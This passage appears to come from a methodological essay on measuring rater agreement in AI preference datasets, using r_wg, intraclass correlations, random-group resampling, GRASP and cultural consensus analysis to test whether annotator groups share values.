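For comparisons between two replies, r_wg in a large group equals (2p − 1)², where p is the majority's share. A cutoff of 0.70 therefore requires a majority of about 92 percent. Because r_wg also equals 2P − 1, where P is the share of rater pairs that agree, the same cutoff requires 85 percent of pairs to agree. The other boundaries convert the same way.

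| LeBreton and Senter's label | r_wg | Majority in a large group | Agreement between pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of agreement | up to 0.30 | up to 77 percent | up to 65 percent |
| Weak | 0.31–0.50 | 77–85 percent | 65–75 percent |
| Moderate | 0.51–0.70 | 85–92 percent | 75–85 percent |
| Strong | 0.71–0.90 | 92–97 percent | 85–95 percent |
| Very strong | above 0.90 | above 97 percent | above 95 percent |

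These are demanding standards. A candidate who wins 77 percent of the vote wins by a landslide, but the voters would barely reach "weak agreement". Such a strict standard is reasonable if the claim is that a group shares a value, since at 77 percent nearly a quarter of the group does not share it.

The bands don't suit single comparisons with few raters. With ten raters, a unanimous vote gives an r_wg of 1, a 9–1 vote gives 0.60 and an 8–2 vote gives 0.29, so no vote can fall in the "strong" band. With fewer than 14 raters, one dissenter puts a comparison below 0.70. A developer should therefore apply any cutoff to the average r_wg over many comparisons and report how much r_wg varies among them.

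The rules for the other two indices do not carry over to pairwise choices. With two options, the A/6 cutoff is 0.33, and a 79–21 split passes even though its r_wg is only about 0.33. The a_wg index is worse, since every vote that isn't unanimous gets −1, whether the split is 99–1 or 50–50. The mean of a two-option vote determines how the votes were divided, so the observed variance is always the largest possible for that mean.

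### Agreement rates in recent preference data

InstructGPT's labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time, which gives an agreement index of 0.46, or weak agreement. That rate was typical for early preference data. *TaP* (2025), which describes an automated way of producing such data, compares its own annotators' agreement with a range of 60 to 75 percent, or an index of 0.20 to 0.50. Its annotators agreed somewhat more often than that on a random sample of 300 prompts, each with two replies.

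In two projects, specialists or trained annotators judged longer texts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test for reward models in law, used a double-blind check on 5 percent of its 1,331 pairs of answers.

Other projects let raters declare a tie. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, more than one annotator judged 154 pairs of results. With three possible answers, 2P − 1 no longer applies, so the table uses S = (3P − 1)/2.

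| Project | Agreement between pairs of raters | Index |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 73 percent | 0.46 |
| *TaP* | nearly 80 percent | nearly 0.60 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71.4 percent | 0.43 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | about 80 percent | about 0.60 |
| MultiPref experts, in *Whose Gold?* | 49.9 percent, with ties | 0.25 |
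| *ReFigBench* | 59.1 percent, with ties | 0.39 |

None of them reaches 0.70. The legal figure is also imprecise because it comes from about 67 pairs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 90 percent, which would put the index between 0.40 and 0.80. Those pairs had also passed verification, so people may agree on them more often than on unselected pairs.

Researchers in different fields label these numbers differently. Agreement among the experts who compared research reports was 0.428 on Fleiss' kappa, another chance-corrected index. The paper calls this "moderate agreement", following a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. LeBreton and Senter would call an r_wg of 0.43 weak. The experts' agreement also varied by topic, from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts, so a single label for the whole dataset would hide the lower agreement on the arts, which matters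 to anyone making claims about taste.

The formula 2P − 1 does not work for the two figures that include ties. For the MultiPref experts, it would give almost exactly zero, as if they had tossed coins. Some of the experts' disagreement may also be about when to call a tie. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators compared the aesthetic quality of images, one annotator never declared a tie and another did so on 25.7 percent of pairs. Two people with the same taste but different habits about ties will often give different answers. Scoring the three answers as 1, 2 and 3 and calculating r_wg reduces this problem, because a tie then counts as halfway between the two choices.

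Raters may be unable to meet a cutoff of 85 percent on some comparisons, whatever their values. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days and preferred the same reply in only 68 percent of them. If raters' lapses are independent, we can't expect them to agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. A low index might then reflect close calls or inattention rather than a conflict of values.

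### Why combining comparisons inflates agreement

A developer with an average r_wg of 0.46 can make it look much better with the multi-question formula, r_wg(J). Treating ten comparisons as ten questions about one quality gives

r_wg(10) = (10 × 0.46)/(10 × 0.46 + 0.54) = 0.89

Three comparisons are enough to pass 0.70. If pairs of raters agreed only 55 percent of the time, the index for each comparison would be 0.10, but combining 100 comparisons would raise it to 0.92, or "very strong" agreement. Ordinary surveys have the same problem to a lesser degree. O'Neill shows that ten questions on a five-point scale together still score 0.77 when the variance is three-quarters of what random answers would produce.

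The formula assumes that the questions are interchangeable and measure one quality, but the comparisons in a preference dataset may involve a panicking user, a recipe or a computer program. If the left reply is coded as 1 and the right as 2, a rater's average doesn't measure anything meaningful, because swapping the two replies in one comparison would change every rater's average without changing anyone's opinion.

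The combined figure can also hide people who dissent consistently. Suppose ten raters split 8–2 on ten comparisons, and the same two people are in the minority every time. Each comparison has an r_wg of 0.29, but combining them gives 0.80. Averaging removes none of the disagreement, because the two dissenters are as far from the others across all ten comparisons as they are on any one.

A developer could combine comparisons that all test one preference, such as ten choices between a warm and a blunt reply to a distressed user, provided the votes are recorded as "warm" or "blunt" and the same people don't dissent each time. For a general preference dataset, the average of the separate values is the accurate figure.

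This also affects comparisons with workplace research, where many scales have several questions. Nijstad and colleagues found a mean r_wg of 0.88 in their sample of team studies, far above 0.46. But if a scale has five questions, a combined value of 0.88 corresponds to only about 0.59 per question, roughly what 80 percent agreement gives for pairwise choices.

### Better than chance is a different standard

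A cutoff such as 0.70 is a practical standard meant to show whether people agree enough for some purpose. A significance test instead tests whether raters who answered at random would be likely to agree as much as these raters did, so the same ratings can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose 1,000 raters split 54 to 46 percent over two replies. If they had all tossed coins, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time, so the result is statistically significant. But r_wg is only 0.006, which means the raters barely agree. With few raters, even a unanimous vote may not be significant. Three raters choosing at random are unanimous on 25 percent of comparisons, and five on about 6 percent, so a 5–0 vote misses the usual 5 percent standard and 6–0 is the smallest vote that meets it.

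Workplace studies offer similar cases. In *Research data sharing in the Australian national science agency*, agreement about support from peers averaged 0.68, just below the conventional cutoff but higher than chance would produce. *Context matters* examined 47 organizations. Agreement on questions about employees' own experience averaged 0.74, above the cutoff, but was not statistically significant in 11 percent of the organizations.

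Researchers used to test r_wg with the chi-square distribution. Dunlap, Burke and Smith-Crowe (2003), in *Accurate tests of statistical significance for r(WG) and average deviation interrater agreement*, showed that this test was far too conservative, so it often missed real agreement. They proposed simulating many groups of random raters and counting how often those groups agree as closely as the real one. The simulation still needs an assumption about how random raters respond. Smith-Crowe, Burke and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance Criteria for the rWG and Average Deviation Interrater Agreement Indices*, objected that existing significance guidelines apply mostly under conditions that many researchers consider rare.

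The assumption of coin tossing can matter a great deal for annotation. The three experts who judged each pair of research reports were unanimous on 57.8 percent of pairs, far above the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. But if raters chose the longer reply 80 percent of the time regardless of its content, three of them would be unanimous on 52 percent of comparisons. There is no evidence that these experts did so. Still, a developer learns very little by ruling out random choice, since hardly anyone suspects paid annotators of it.

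Neither standard can be applied if only one person judged each item. In PRISM, the dataset with participants from many countries, each conversation has one participant, so *Whose Gold?* treats differences between pools of raters on the same item as undefined. HelpSteer2, another widely used dataset, contains only combined scores without annotator identities, so its users can't calculate agreement from the published data, even if several people rated every reply. A developer in either position can't claim to have passed any cutoff.

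### Fixed cutoffs or graded judgment

The best argument for a fixed cutoff is that it makes a poor result harder to explain away. A company that has paid for 50,000 comparisons and obtained an index of 0.46 will be tempted to call this "moderate", cite a published scale that uses the word for that value, and keep describing the result as its users' values. It could also change the null distribution or combine the comparisons until the index improved. If the company had committed in advance to a cutoff of 0.70, with the index calculated in a specified way, readers could see that it had failed. An arbitrary cutoff can serve this purpose as well as a principled one.

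But a single cutoff can't mean the same thing everywhere. Burke, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2022), in *The Relative Importance and Interaction of Contextual and Methodological Predictors*, combined studies of work climate to find what affects their mean r_wg. They used a method that repeatedly divides studies into groups by whichever feature best separates their results. Four features mattered: the average number of people per group, how individualist or collectivist the culture was, the number of questions in the scale, and the scale's reliability. The last two concern the questionnaire, and could help one project pass a cutoff that another fails even if people's views are equally close. The effect of culture is harder to interpret, because people in some countries may share more of their perceptions or may only answer surveys more alike. A developer comparing annotators in Japan and the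 United States therefore shouldn't assume that a gap in r_wg measures a gap in shared values.

Researchers can also apply fixed cutoffs without thinking. Biemann, Cole and Voelpel (2012), in *Within-group agreement*, warn leadership researchers against using r_wg as the only justification for averaging ratings. O'Neill would report indices from several families, judge them together with evidence of reliability and validity, and avoid an all-or-nothing rule. Nijstad and colleagues argue that low agreement is not a "fatal flaw" if researchers have defined and measured the property carefully, and that researchers should then investigate why people differ.

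Graded judgment is the better principle, but developers should make most of the judgment before they see the ratings. O'Neill also recommends choosing practical standards in advance. A developer can choose a different cutoff for each claim, depending on what would happen if the claim were wrong. For a default tone that users can change with one setting, a 75 percent majority may be enough, and the developer can call it a majority. If a company intends to tell a regulator that people in a country share a view about how chatbots should discuss suicide, it is not unreasonable to require 92 percent agreement, and the company should also show that no large group within the country dissents.

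Outsiders could check a plain commitment more easily than an agreement index alone. A developer might write, before collecting any data: "We will say that these raters share a preference for sympathetic replies only if an average of at least 85 percent choose the sympathetic reply across 200 randomly chosen prompts, with 20 raters each." If the result is 78 percent, the developer can still use the data and report that most raters preferred sympathy, but can't say that they all value it.

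## Checking that group membership affects the ratings

Suppose 92 percent of a large sample of Brazilians choose the sympathetic reply to a distressed user. Their r_wg is 0.71, which passes the usual cutoff, and the developer announces that its chatbot reflects a Brazilian value. If 92 percent of people in Japan, Kenya and Canada would choose the same reply, Brazilians do share the preference, but it isn't specific to them, and a model trained on Canadians would have learned it too. The developer can't discover this from r_wg, because the formula uses only one group's ratings.

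Organizational researchers use two intraclass correlations, ICC(1) and ICC(2), to check whether group membership affects the ratings. ICC(1) is the share of the variance in individual ratings that group membership accounts for. ICC(2) measures how reliably the groups' mean ratings distinguish the groups.

### Calculating ICC(1) and ICC(2)

Both indices come from the analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the differences within them. Groups X, Y and Z, the three groups of ten who rated a reply's helpfulness, had means of 4, 3 and 3. The variances within the groups were 0.44, 4.44 and 0.44, and their average, 1.78, is the within-group mean square, or MSW. The variance of the three means is 0.33. Multiplying that by ten, the number of raters per group, gives the between-group mean square, or MSB, of 3.33.

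The multiplication puts the two figures on the same footing. If someone drew groups of ten at random from one pool, their means would still differ by chance, with about a tenth of the variance of individual ratings. MSB and MSW would then be roughly equal, so only the excess of MSB over MSW is evidence that the groups differ. With k raters in each group,

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW)/[MSB + (k − 1)MSW]

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW)/MSB

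For the three groups, ICC(1) is 1.56/19.33 = 0.08, and ICC(2) is 1.56/3.33 = 0.47. Group membership accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in ratings, and the group means don't reliably show which groups rate the reply higher. Even the 8 percent may be due to chance, since randomly assigning raters to groups would produce a ratio of MSB to MSW at least this large about 17 percent of the time.

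Nijstad and colleagues cite the usual benchmarks from LeBreton and Senter. An ICC(1) of 0.01 is a small effect, 0.10 is medium and 0.25 is large, while ICC(2) should ideally exceed 0.60 or 0.70. In the team studies Nijstad and colleagues examined, ICC(1) averaged 0.25 and ICC(2) averaged 0.58.

By these standards the three groups differ by a little less than a medium amount, mostly because group Y's raters split evenly between 1 and 5. Without Y, the average variance inside the groups drops to 0.44, ICC(1) rises to 0.51 and ICC(2) to 0.91, because raters within each of the other two groups mostly agree and the two groups clearly differ from each other. James pointed out that the method assumes about the same amount of disagreement inside each group, and that researchers can't properly use it otherwise. A developer should therefore look at each group's variance before calculating an index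 across all of them.

An ICC(1) from only two groups is also extremely imprecise. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around the 0.51 for X and Z runs from 0.08 to almost 1, because the calculation treats the groups as a sample of all possible groups, and there are only two. A developer comparing two countries would do better to report the difference between their mean ratings, with its margin of error.

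### Large groups have reliable means

The two indices are connected through group size:

ICC(2) = k × ICC(1)/[1 + (k − 1) × ICC(1)]

| ICC(1) | ICC(2) with 5 raters per group | With 20 | With 200 | Raters per group needed for an ICC(2) of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.80 | about 115 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 7 |

In the top row, hiring more raters raises ICC(2) from 0.09 to 0.80, although the groups are as similar as before. Suppose that in many countries, the share of people who approve of a reply is typically 7 percentage points above or below 50 percent, which gives an ICC(1) of about 0.02. You can't tell from five people whether a country is at 43 or 57 percent, but you usually can from 200. The developer could then correctly say that the country's average is reliable and differs from those of other countries. Yet someone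 who guessed that a person from the 57 percent country approved of the reply would be wrong 43 percent of the time.

A majority of that size may justify choosing a default reply, but even a high ICC(2) does not make that reply what people in the country want.

James had already seen researchers mistake a result about group averages for one about individuals. In 1977 John Drexler reported that organizations accounted for 42 percent of the variance in climate, using data from 6,996 people in 1,256 workgroups and 21 organizations. Other researchers cited the figure as proof that employees of the same organization agree. But Drexler had averaged each workgroup's answers before the analysis, which removed all the disagreement within workgroups. *Aggregation Bias in Estimates of Perceptual Agreement* (James, 1981) showed that the figure for individuals is 42 percent multiplied by the share of individual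 variance that lies between workgroups.

James did not have Drexler's data, so he took that second proportion from another study, where its median was 0.325 and its highest value was 0.504. Those two values give 14 percent and 21 percent, respectively. He also worked backward from the average workgroup size of 5.6 people and got 12 percent, which was the median in earlier studies of individuals.

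It is easy to make the same mistake with panels of annotators. James imagined ten people rating each of 100 jobs, with an ICC(1) of 0.30. If a researcher splits each ten into two groups of five and correlates the groups' averages across the jobs, the correlation is 0.68, even though agreement between individuals hasn't changed. Suppose the average scores of 50 Brazilians and 50 Japanese correlate at 0.95 across a set of chatbot replies. If nationality made no difference to the ratings, one Brazilian's scores and one Japanese person's would correlate at only about 0.28. The averages are closely correlated, but that doesn't mean that individuals in the two countries largely agree about the replies.

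### Agreement and group differences in a real survey

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and reported dispensing errors* gives all three indices for 3,654 staff at 546 Swedish pharmacies.

| Topic | Average r_wg(J) | ICC(1) | ICC(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety climate | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Teamwork climate | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Working conditions | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
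| Perceptions of management | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Stress recognition | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Staff agreed most about safety climate and much less about management, but the pharmacy they worked in accounted for more of the variance in their views of management. This may be because safety is fairly similar throughout a regulated industry, while managers vary. A researcher who ranked the topics by r_wg(J) alone would get a poor idea of which topics the pharmacies differ on.

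The ICC(2) values are modest partly because the pharmacies average fewer than seven respondents each. With 50 respondents per pharmacy and the same ICC(1), the ICC(2) for safety climate would be 0.90.

The pharmacy accounts for only 4 percent of the variance in stress recognition, but this is still statistically significant at the 1 percent level. James considered significance tests trivial compared with the size of the ICC(1).

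### High agreement in groups that don't exist

Researchers can check directly whether membership matters by comparing real groups with invented ones. In *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015) compared a large multinational sample of student teams with randomly generated "pseudo teams", whose members had not been describing the same team. The results supported the existing cutoffs for the ICCs. But they also suggested that r_wg can reach generally accepted values under some circumstances even without a shared target, which the paper calls pseudo-agreement. Woehr and colleagues conclude that when the ICCs are low, it is difficult to tell whether a high r_wg shows agreement or pseudo-agreement.

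Agreement within groups can be high even when membership has no effect on the ratings. Suppose 20 percent of all students rate their team 3 out of 5, 60 percent rate it 4 and 20 percent rate it 5, whatever team they are in. The variance is 0.4, so groups picked at random will have an average r_wg of 0.80. This may be more likely with some questions than others. *Is everyone in agreement?* found high agreement within groups on questions that were evaluative or about socially undesirable things. If annotators everywhere say that a chatbot shouldn't mock a grieving user, each country's annotators will agree closely, and so will any random mixture of them.

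Paul Bliese and colleagues turned the idea into a test called random group resampling. The researcher randomly assigns everyone to new groups of the same sizes as the real ones and calculates the variance inside each new group. The researcher repeats this many times, then compares these variances with those of the real groups. Bliese demonstrates the test in *Multilevel Models in R*, using survey answers from 5,400 people in 99 groups.

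On a question about how many hours people worked, the average variance was 2.65 in the real groups and 3.32 in 990 random ones. Using a uniform null distribution over the question's 11 answer options, r_wg was 0.74 for the real groups and 0.67 for the random ones, so most of the apparent agreement had nothing to do with belonging to the same group. The difference was still far too large to be due to chance, and ICC(1) was 0.17. The random groups also help identify individual real groups with unusually high agreement. Only 5 percent of the random groups had a variance below 2.17, compared with 32 of the 99 real groups.

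Ratings of leadership are a stronger warning that high agreement may have little to do with group membership. On 11 questions combined, the real groups had an average r_wg(J) of 0.89, which LeBreton and Senter would call strong agreement. But the variance of people's overall leadership scores was only 14 percent smaller in real groups than in random ones. If the same was roughly true of the separate questions, the random groups would have had an r_wg(J) of about 0.85.

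Unlike the null distributions discussed earlier, random groups don't require a guess about how lenient raters are. They are drawn from the same annotators, so the baseline already includes any leniency that all annotators share. It also includes any values they share. Random groups will agree as much as national ones if annotators in every country favor honest replies, and also if they all favor longer ones. The test can therefore identify what is particular to a group, but it can't show whether what all the groups share is a value or a bad habit.

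### Running the test on annotators

Employees in different firms describe different workplaces, but annotators in different countries can rate the same replies. Even a random mix of annotators may therefore agree somewhat because they read the same text. With annotators, the test shows whether people from the same country agree more than that.

To run the test, a developer needs items that raters from every group have judged. The plan described earlier has 60 such items, rated by 20 people from each of two countries. The developer calculates how often pairs of raters from the same country agree, then shuffles the country labels among the 40 people and recalculates, repeating this a thousand times or more. If 300 of 1,000 shuffles produce at least as much agreement as the real labels, the ratings contain no good evidence that country affects them.

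The developer should shuffle the country labels between people, keeping each person's judgments together. A rater who prefers blunt replies will keep choosing them, and treating that rater's 60 choices as if they came from 60 independent people would make a small difference between countries look much more certain than it is. The number of people also limits what the test can show. Three raters from each of two countries can be relabeled in only 20 ways, so even if the real labels give one country the highest agreement of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

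When there are few groups, comparing them with random groups understates the effect of membership. If 20 people are drawn at random from 20 Brazilians and 20 Japanese, almost half of the possible pairs among them will be compatriots. Suppose compatriots agree on 76 percent of comparisons and people from different countries on 70 percent. Random groups will then agree on about 73 percent, so the gap of 6 points will look like 3. This hardly mattered with Bliese's 99 groups, but a developer with two or three should compare pairs from the same group directly with pairs from different groups.

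The developer should also avoid averaging each rater's scores over all the replies before calculating ICC(1). If Brazilians give warm replies a 5 and blunt ones a 3, while Japanese raters do the reverse, both countries average 4 and ICC(1) for those averages will be about zero. Averaging keeps differences in how generous raters are but removes the disagreement about warmth. Calculating ICC(1) for each reply, or separately for warm and blunt replies, avoids this.

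The more recent *Central tendency and matched difference approaches for assessing interrater agreement* compares r_wg, average deviation and ICC(1) in actual and random groups, and calculates confidence intervals for the differences by repeatedly resampling the data. These intervals are more useful than a significance test alone because they estimate how much group membership adds to agreement.

### GRASP, a method built for annotation data

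*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar comparison designed for annotators. It is meant to help developers decide which kinds of diversity to recruit for, since a pool can't be balanced on every characteristic at once.

GRASP measures how much the members of a group, such as women or people under 30, agree with one another (in-group cohesion) and with everyone outside the group (cross-group cohesion). Dividing the first by the second gives the group association index. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other, and a higher value means that they agree more among themselves.

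The ratio is needed because either quantity alone is ambiguous. High in-group cohesion may only mean that the task is easy and everyone agrees. If both quantities are low, raters may find it hard to agree with anyone. The table shows how the ratio works when cohesion is simply the percentage of pairs that agree on whether a reply is acceptable.

| Approval in the group | Approval outside it | In-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Ratio |
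|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 70 percent | 58 percent | 58 percent | 1.00 |
| 95 percent | 5 percent | 90.5 percent | 9.5 percent | 9.5 |
| 90 percent | 70 percent | 82 percent | 66 percent | 1.24 |
| 70 percent | 90 percent | 58 percent | 66 percent | 0.88 |

Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a ratio below 1 points to systematic disagreement that the group's label doesn't capture, for instance because the group contains subgroups that agree with outsiders. A ratio below 1 can also occur, as in the last row, when the group leans the same way as everyone else but is less united, so its members match outsiders more often than they match each other. A developer should check the approval rates before looking for hidden subgroups.

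The size of the ratio also depends heavily on how the developer measures cohesion. If members agree with each other 60 percent of the time and with outsiders 55 percent of the time, the ratio is 1.09. Correcting both figures for the 50 percent agreement expected from coin tosses gives 0.20 and 0.10, and the ratio becomes 2. Prabhakaran and colleagues mainly use chance-corrected measures, Krippendorff's alpha within groups and a corresponding index across them. They also offer measures based on each group's most popular answer and on how evenly its answers are spread, and say the choice has to suit the data. Ratios from projects that measured cohesion differently therefore aren't comparable. A ratio of two very small numbers can also be large even though the group barely differs from anyone else. Publishing both cohesion figures beside the ratio would let readers see this.

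GRASP uses the shuffling test described above. It shuffles the raters' demographic profiles, leaves their annotations in place, and counts how often the shuffled data give a more extreme value than the real data. Prabhakaran and colleagues chose this test because ordinary tests wrongly assume that every annotation is independent. Their version is lenient because it counts only shuffles that are more extreme in the same direction as the real result, so a 5 percent threshold flags about 10 percent of groups that are not unusual. They also report which results survive the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. Developers who test many groups should rely on the corrected results.

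To guide recruitment, Prabhakaran and colleagues summarize each characteristic, such as age or region, by the highest ratio among its groups. This identifies a characteristic that matters for only one group, which an average could hide. But the highest of eight ratios tends to exceed the higher of two by chance alone, so a characteristic with many groups can look more important than it is.

GRASP needs many raters per item. Prabhakaran and colleagues analyzed two datasets, one in which all 104 raters judged all 350 conversations and another in which at least 24 people judged each item. They propose collecting this many ratings per item early in a project, finding out which rater characteristics matter, and then recruiting a smaller pool that varies on those. They acknowledge that GRASP doesn't separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement that arises because, say, one platform trained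 its raters badly. If a developer hired all its Kenyan raters through one vendor and all its Canadian raters through another, a difference between the vendors would show up in the test as a difference between the countries.

### Must groups differ before their ratings can be pooled?

Climate researchers have argued over whether this evidence is needed before averaging a group's ratings. Jennifer George joined James in 1993 to argue that it is not. According to Chan, they held that agreement within a group justifies averaging its members' answers, whether or not other groups differ.

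Before changing his mind, James had recommended averaging only when an intraclass correlation was high enough, and in 1982 he considered a minimum ICC(1) of 0.70. No legitimate estimate in the literature exceeded 0.50, so that minimum would have left no organizational climates to study. He then examined the business machines technicians mentioned earlier, 7,180 people in 60 similar offices. ICC(1) was between 0.01 and 0.10 on all 11 aspects of climate, but on nine of them, r_wg(J) reached 0.70 in at least 88 percent of the offices. James concluded that the technicians agreed, and that ICC(1) was low because the company had hired similar people to work in similar places.

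Chan accepts that agreement is the right criterion when a group property consists in consensus, but he thinks George and James dismissed differences between groups too quickly. If researchers propose that departments have climates but find that departments don't differ, they may have chosen the wrong level. In his example, all the departments in one organization have the same average, while other organizations have different averages. This is evidence for an organizational climate and against departmental ones. Similarly, if raters in São Paulo and Bahia give the same answers but Brazilians and Japanese don't, a developer has some reason to speak of a Brazilian preference but none to speak of a Bahian one.

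Woehr and colleagues' pseudo teams strengthen Chan's case, because James's technicians fit the description of data in which agreement and pseudo-agreement are hard to tell apart. Sixty offices whose staff all avoid the ends of the scale could have produced similar results. Biemann and Heidemeier's *On the usefulness of the ICC(1) and R WG index* recommends relying mainly on ICC(1), with r_wg as additional information, because in simulations ICC(1) affected a study's chance of detecting real relationships and the average r_wg did not. James had conceded the underlying point that if all the offices have nearly the same average, that average can't be strongly related to anything else about them. He replied that it can still be useful for diagnosis, since a company may want to know whether its staff consider their pay fair even if staff everywhere give the same answer.

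James is right about diagnosis, and a developer is often in the position of that company. If it only wants to know whether Brazilians would accept a reply, it needs only an accurate sample of Brazilians. Chan's requirement applies once the developer attributes the preference to being Brazilian, or sells a separate model as adapted to Brazil. Then it has to show that Brazilian ratings differ from another group's, and the result can depend on which group it chooses. Nijstad and colleagues advise researchers to study a more diverse collection of teams because this raises ICC(1). By the same logic, the same Brazilian ratings might differ little from Portuguese ratings but a great deal from Japanese ones. The developer should therefore name the comparison groups before collecting the ratings.

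Concluding that two groups don't differ also requires enough raters. If 92 percent of 40 Brazilians and 92 percent of 40 Canadians accept a reply, the true rates could still be about 12 points apart. A developer that wants to pool the two countries should decide how large a difference it would tolerate and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

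## How much demographic labels and nationality explain in annotation data

If a shuffling test shows that Brazilian raters agree with one another more than with Japanese raters, a developer still needs to explain why before calling the result a Brazilian value. The explanations used for employees often don't apply to annotators.

### Why work teams come to agree

Members of a work team share the same manager, deadlines, successes and failures, so they often describe their situation in similar ways. They also influence one another. In an example from Nijstad and colleagues, people notice that their teammates don't exploit anyone who is vulnerable, so they trust them and become more willing to speak up. Different experiences can also divide a team. If a manager is close to four people and distant with the other four, the two groups will give different but accurate descriptions of the manager's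 leadership.

A team can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organizations attract, hire and keep similar people. If seven of ten employees like a blunt manager and the other three resign, everyone who remains likes the manager.

Few of these processes apply to annotators who share only a demographic label. Two 38-year-old women, one in Lagos and one in Lyon, will probably never meet, and neither can leave her age group if she disagrees with its opinions. If they agree about a chatbot's reply, the reason must be something else, such as similar experiences, the text itself, or how the vendor recruited them.

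### Do women aged 30 to 45 have values as a group?

Nijstad and colleagues treat differences that existed before a team formed as formative. They reason that being assigned to a team doesn't change people's personalities, so the team cannot have caused them.

By this reasoning, "the values of women aged 30 to 45" is only a summary of the views of the women a developer asked, or of a population if the sample represents one, and women who disagree with the majority are not mistaken. The age limits are also arbitrary, since a range of 25 to 40 would give a different average and neither would be wrong.

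Culture could itself be a shared cause, since growing up in Brazil may have shaped Brazilian annotators' values through schools, laws, churches and television. Nijstad and colleagues' rule concerns how a team affects its members, so it doesn't exclude this. Gender and age could also be shared causes if, for example, many women of one generation met the same obstacles at work.

Social scientists disagree about how strongly countries shape people's values. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, report that Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units, while Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. Both could be right, since a country might shift everyone's views a little without removing most of the differences between its people. A national value is therefore possible, but a developer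 still has to show that the raters share one.

### Testing for a single set of answers

Anthropologists have a method for this, called cultural consensus analysis. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced it in 1986 for cases where the researcher doesn't know a culture's answers and has to infer them from interviews. In one of their examples, women in a Guatemalan city shared a set of answers about which diseases are contagious, but not about which ones call for "hot" or "cold" medicines.

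The method assumes that each question has one answer within the culture. Person i knows it with probability dᵢ, called that person's competence, and otherwise guesses. On yes-or-no questions, two people always match when both know the answer, and match half the time when either one guesses. Their rate of agreement, P, is therefore

P = dᵢdⱼ + (1 − dᵢdⱼ)/2, which gives 2P − 1 = dᵢdⱼ

The left side of the second equation is the chance-corrected agreement used earlier for pairwise choices. If three raters have competences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, their pairwise corrected agreements are 0.56, 0.40 and 0.35. A researcher who sees only these three agreements can calculate the first rater's competence as the square root of 0.56 × 0.40/0.35, or 0.8.

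With more raters, the researcher puts the corrected agreement of every pair into a table and runs a factor analysis on the raters instead of the questions. If everyone draws on the same answers, one factor accounts for nearly all the agreement. The usual rule is that the first factor should be at least three times as large as the second and no rater should have a negative competence.

Suppose a pool consists of two equally large camps, and members of the same camp agree 75 percent of the time.

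| Agreement between camps | Corrected agreement within and between camps | First factor divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 0.50 and 0.40 | 9.0 |
| 65 percent | 0.50 and 0.30 | 4.0 |
| 60 percent | 0.50 and 0.20 | 2.3 |
| 50 percent | 0.50 and 0.00 | 1.0 |

The analysis easily detects camps with unrelated opinions, but a pool with a gap of ten points still passes the three-to-one rule. Passing therefore shows that one set of answers is a tolerable approximation for two countries, not that they have the same values.

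The method has other limits for annotation. Like the earlier checks, it can't tell a shared value from a shared habit, such as choosing longer replies. When people report their own tastes, "competence" only measures how typical those tastes are, so a principled dissenter looks ignorant. The method is better suited to questions about what a community accepts. For those questions, a developer could also check whether people who have lived in the country longer score higher, as they should if people learn the answers by living there.

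### Group agreement about safety and offensiveness

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to the two datasets mentioned earlier. In the first, 104 Americans judged the safety of chatbot conversations, and in the second, 4,309 people from 21 countries rated the offensiveness of social media comments. The agreement figures in the table are corrected for chance, and the ratio is the first figure divided by the second.

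| Group | Raters | Agreement inside | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety* | | | | |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| *Offensiveness* | | | | |
| Women | 2,119 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 1.02 |
| Aged 30 to 50 | 1,495 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.85 |
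| North America | 551 | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 530 | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |

In the safety data, neither age nor gender had a significant effect on its own. White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", and theirs was the only ratio that remained significant after correction for testing many groups. There were only nine of them, so it would be rash to generalize to White American men.

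Region mattered more for offensiveness. The ratios for North America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe all remained significant after the correction, while being a woman made no significant difference. People aged 30 to 50 agreed significantly more with people of other ages than with one another. These results give little support to a developer planning to publish the shared standards of women aged 30 to 45, although Prabhakaran and colleagues did not report that combination.

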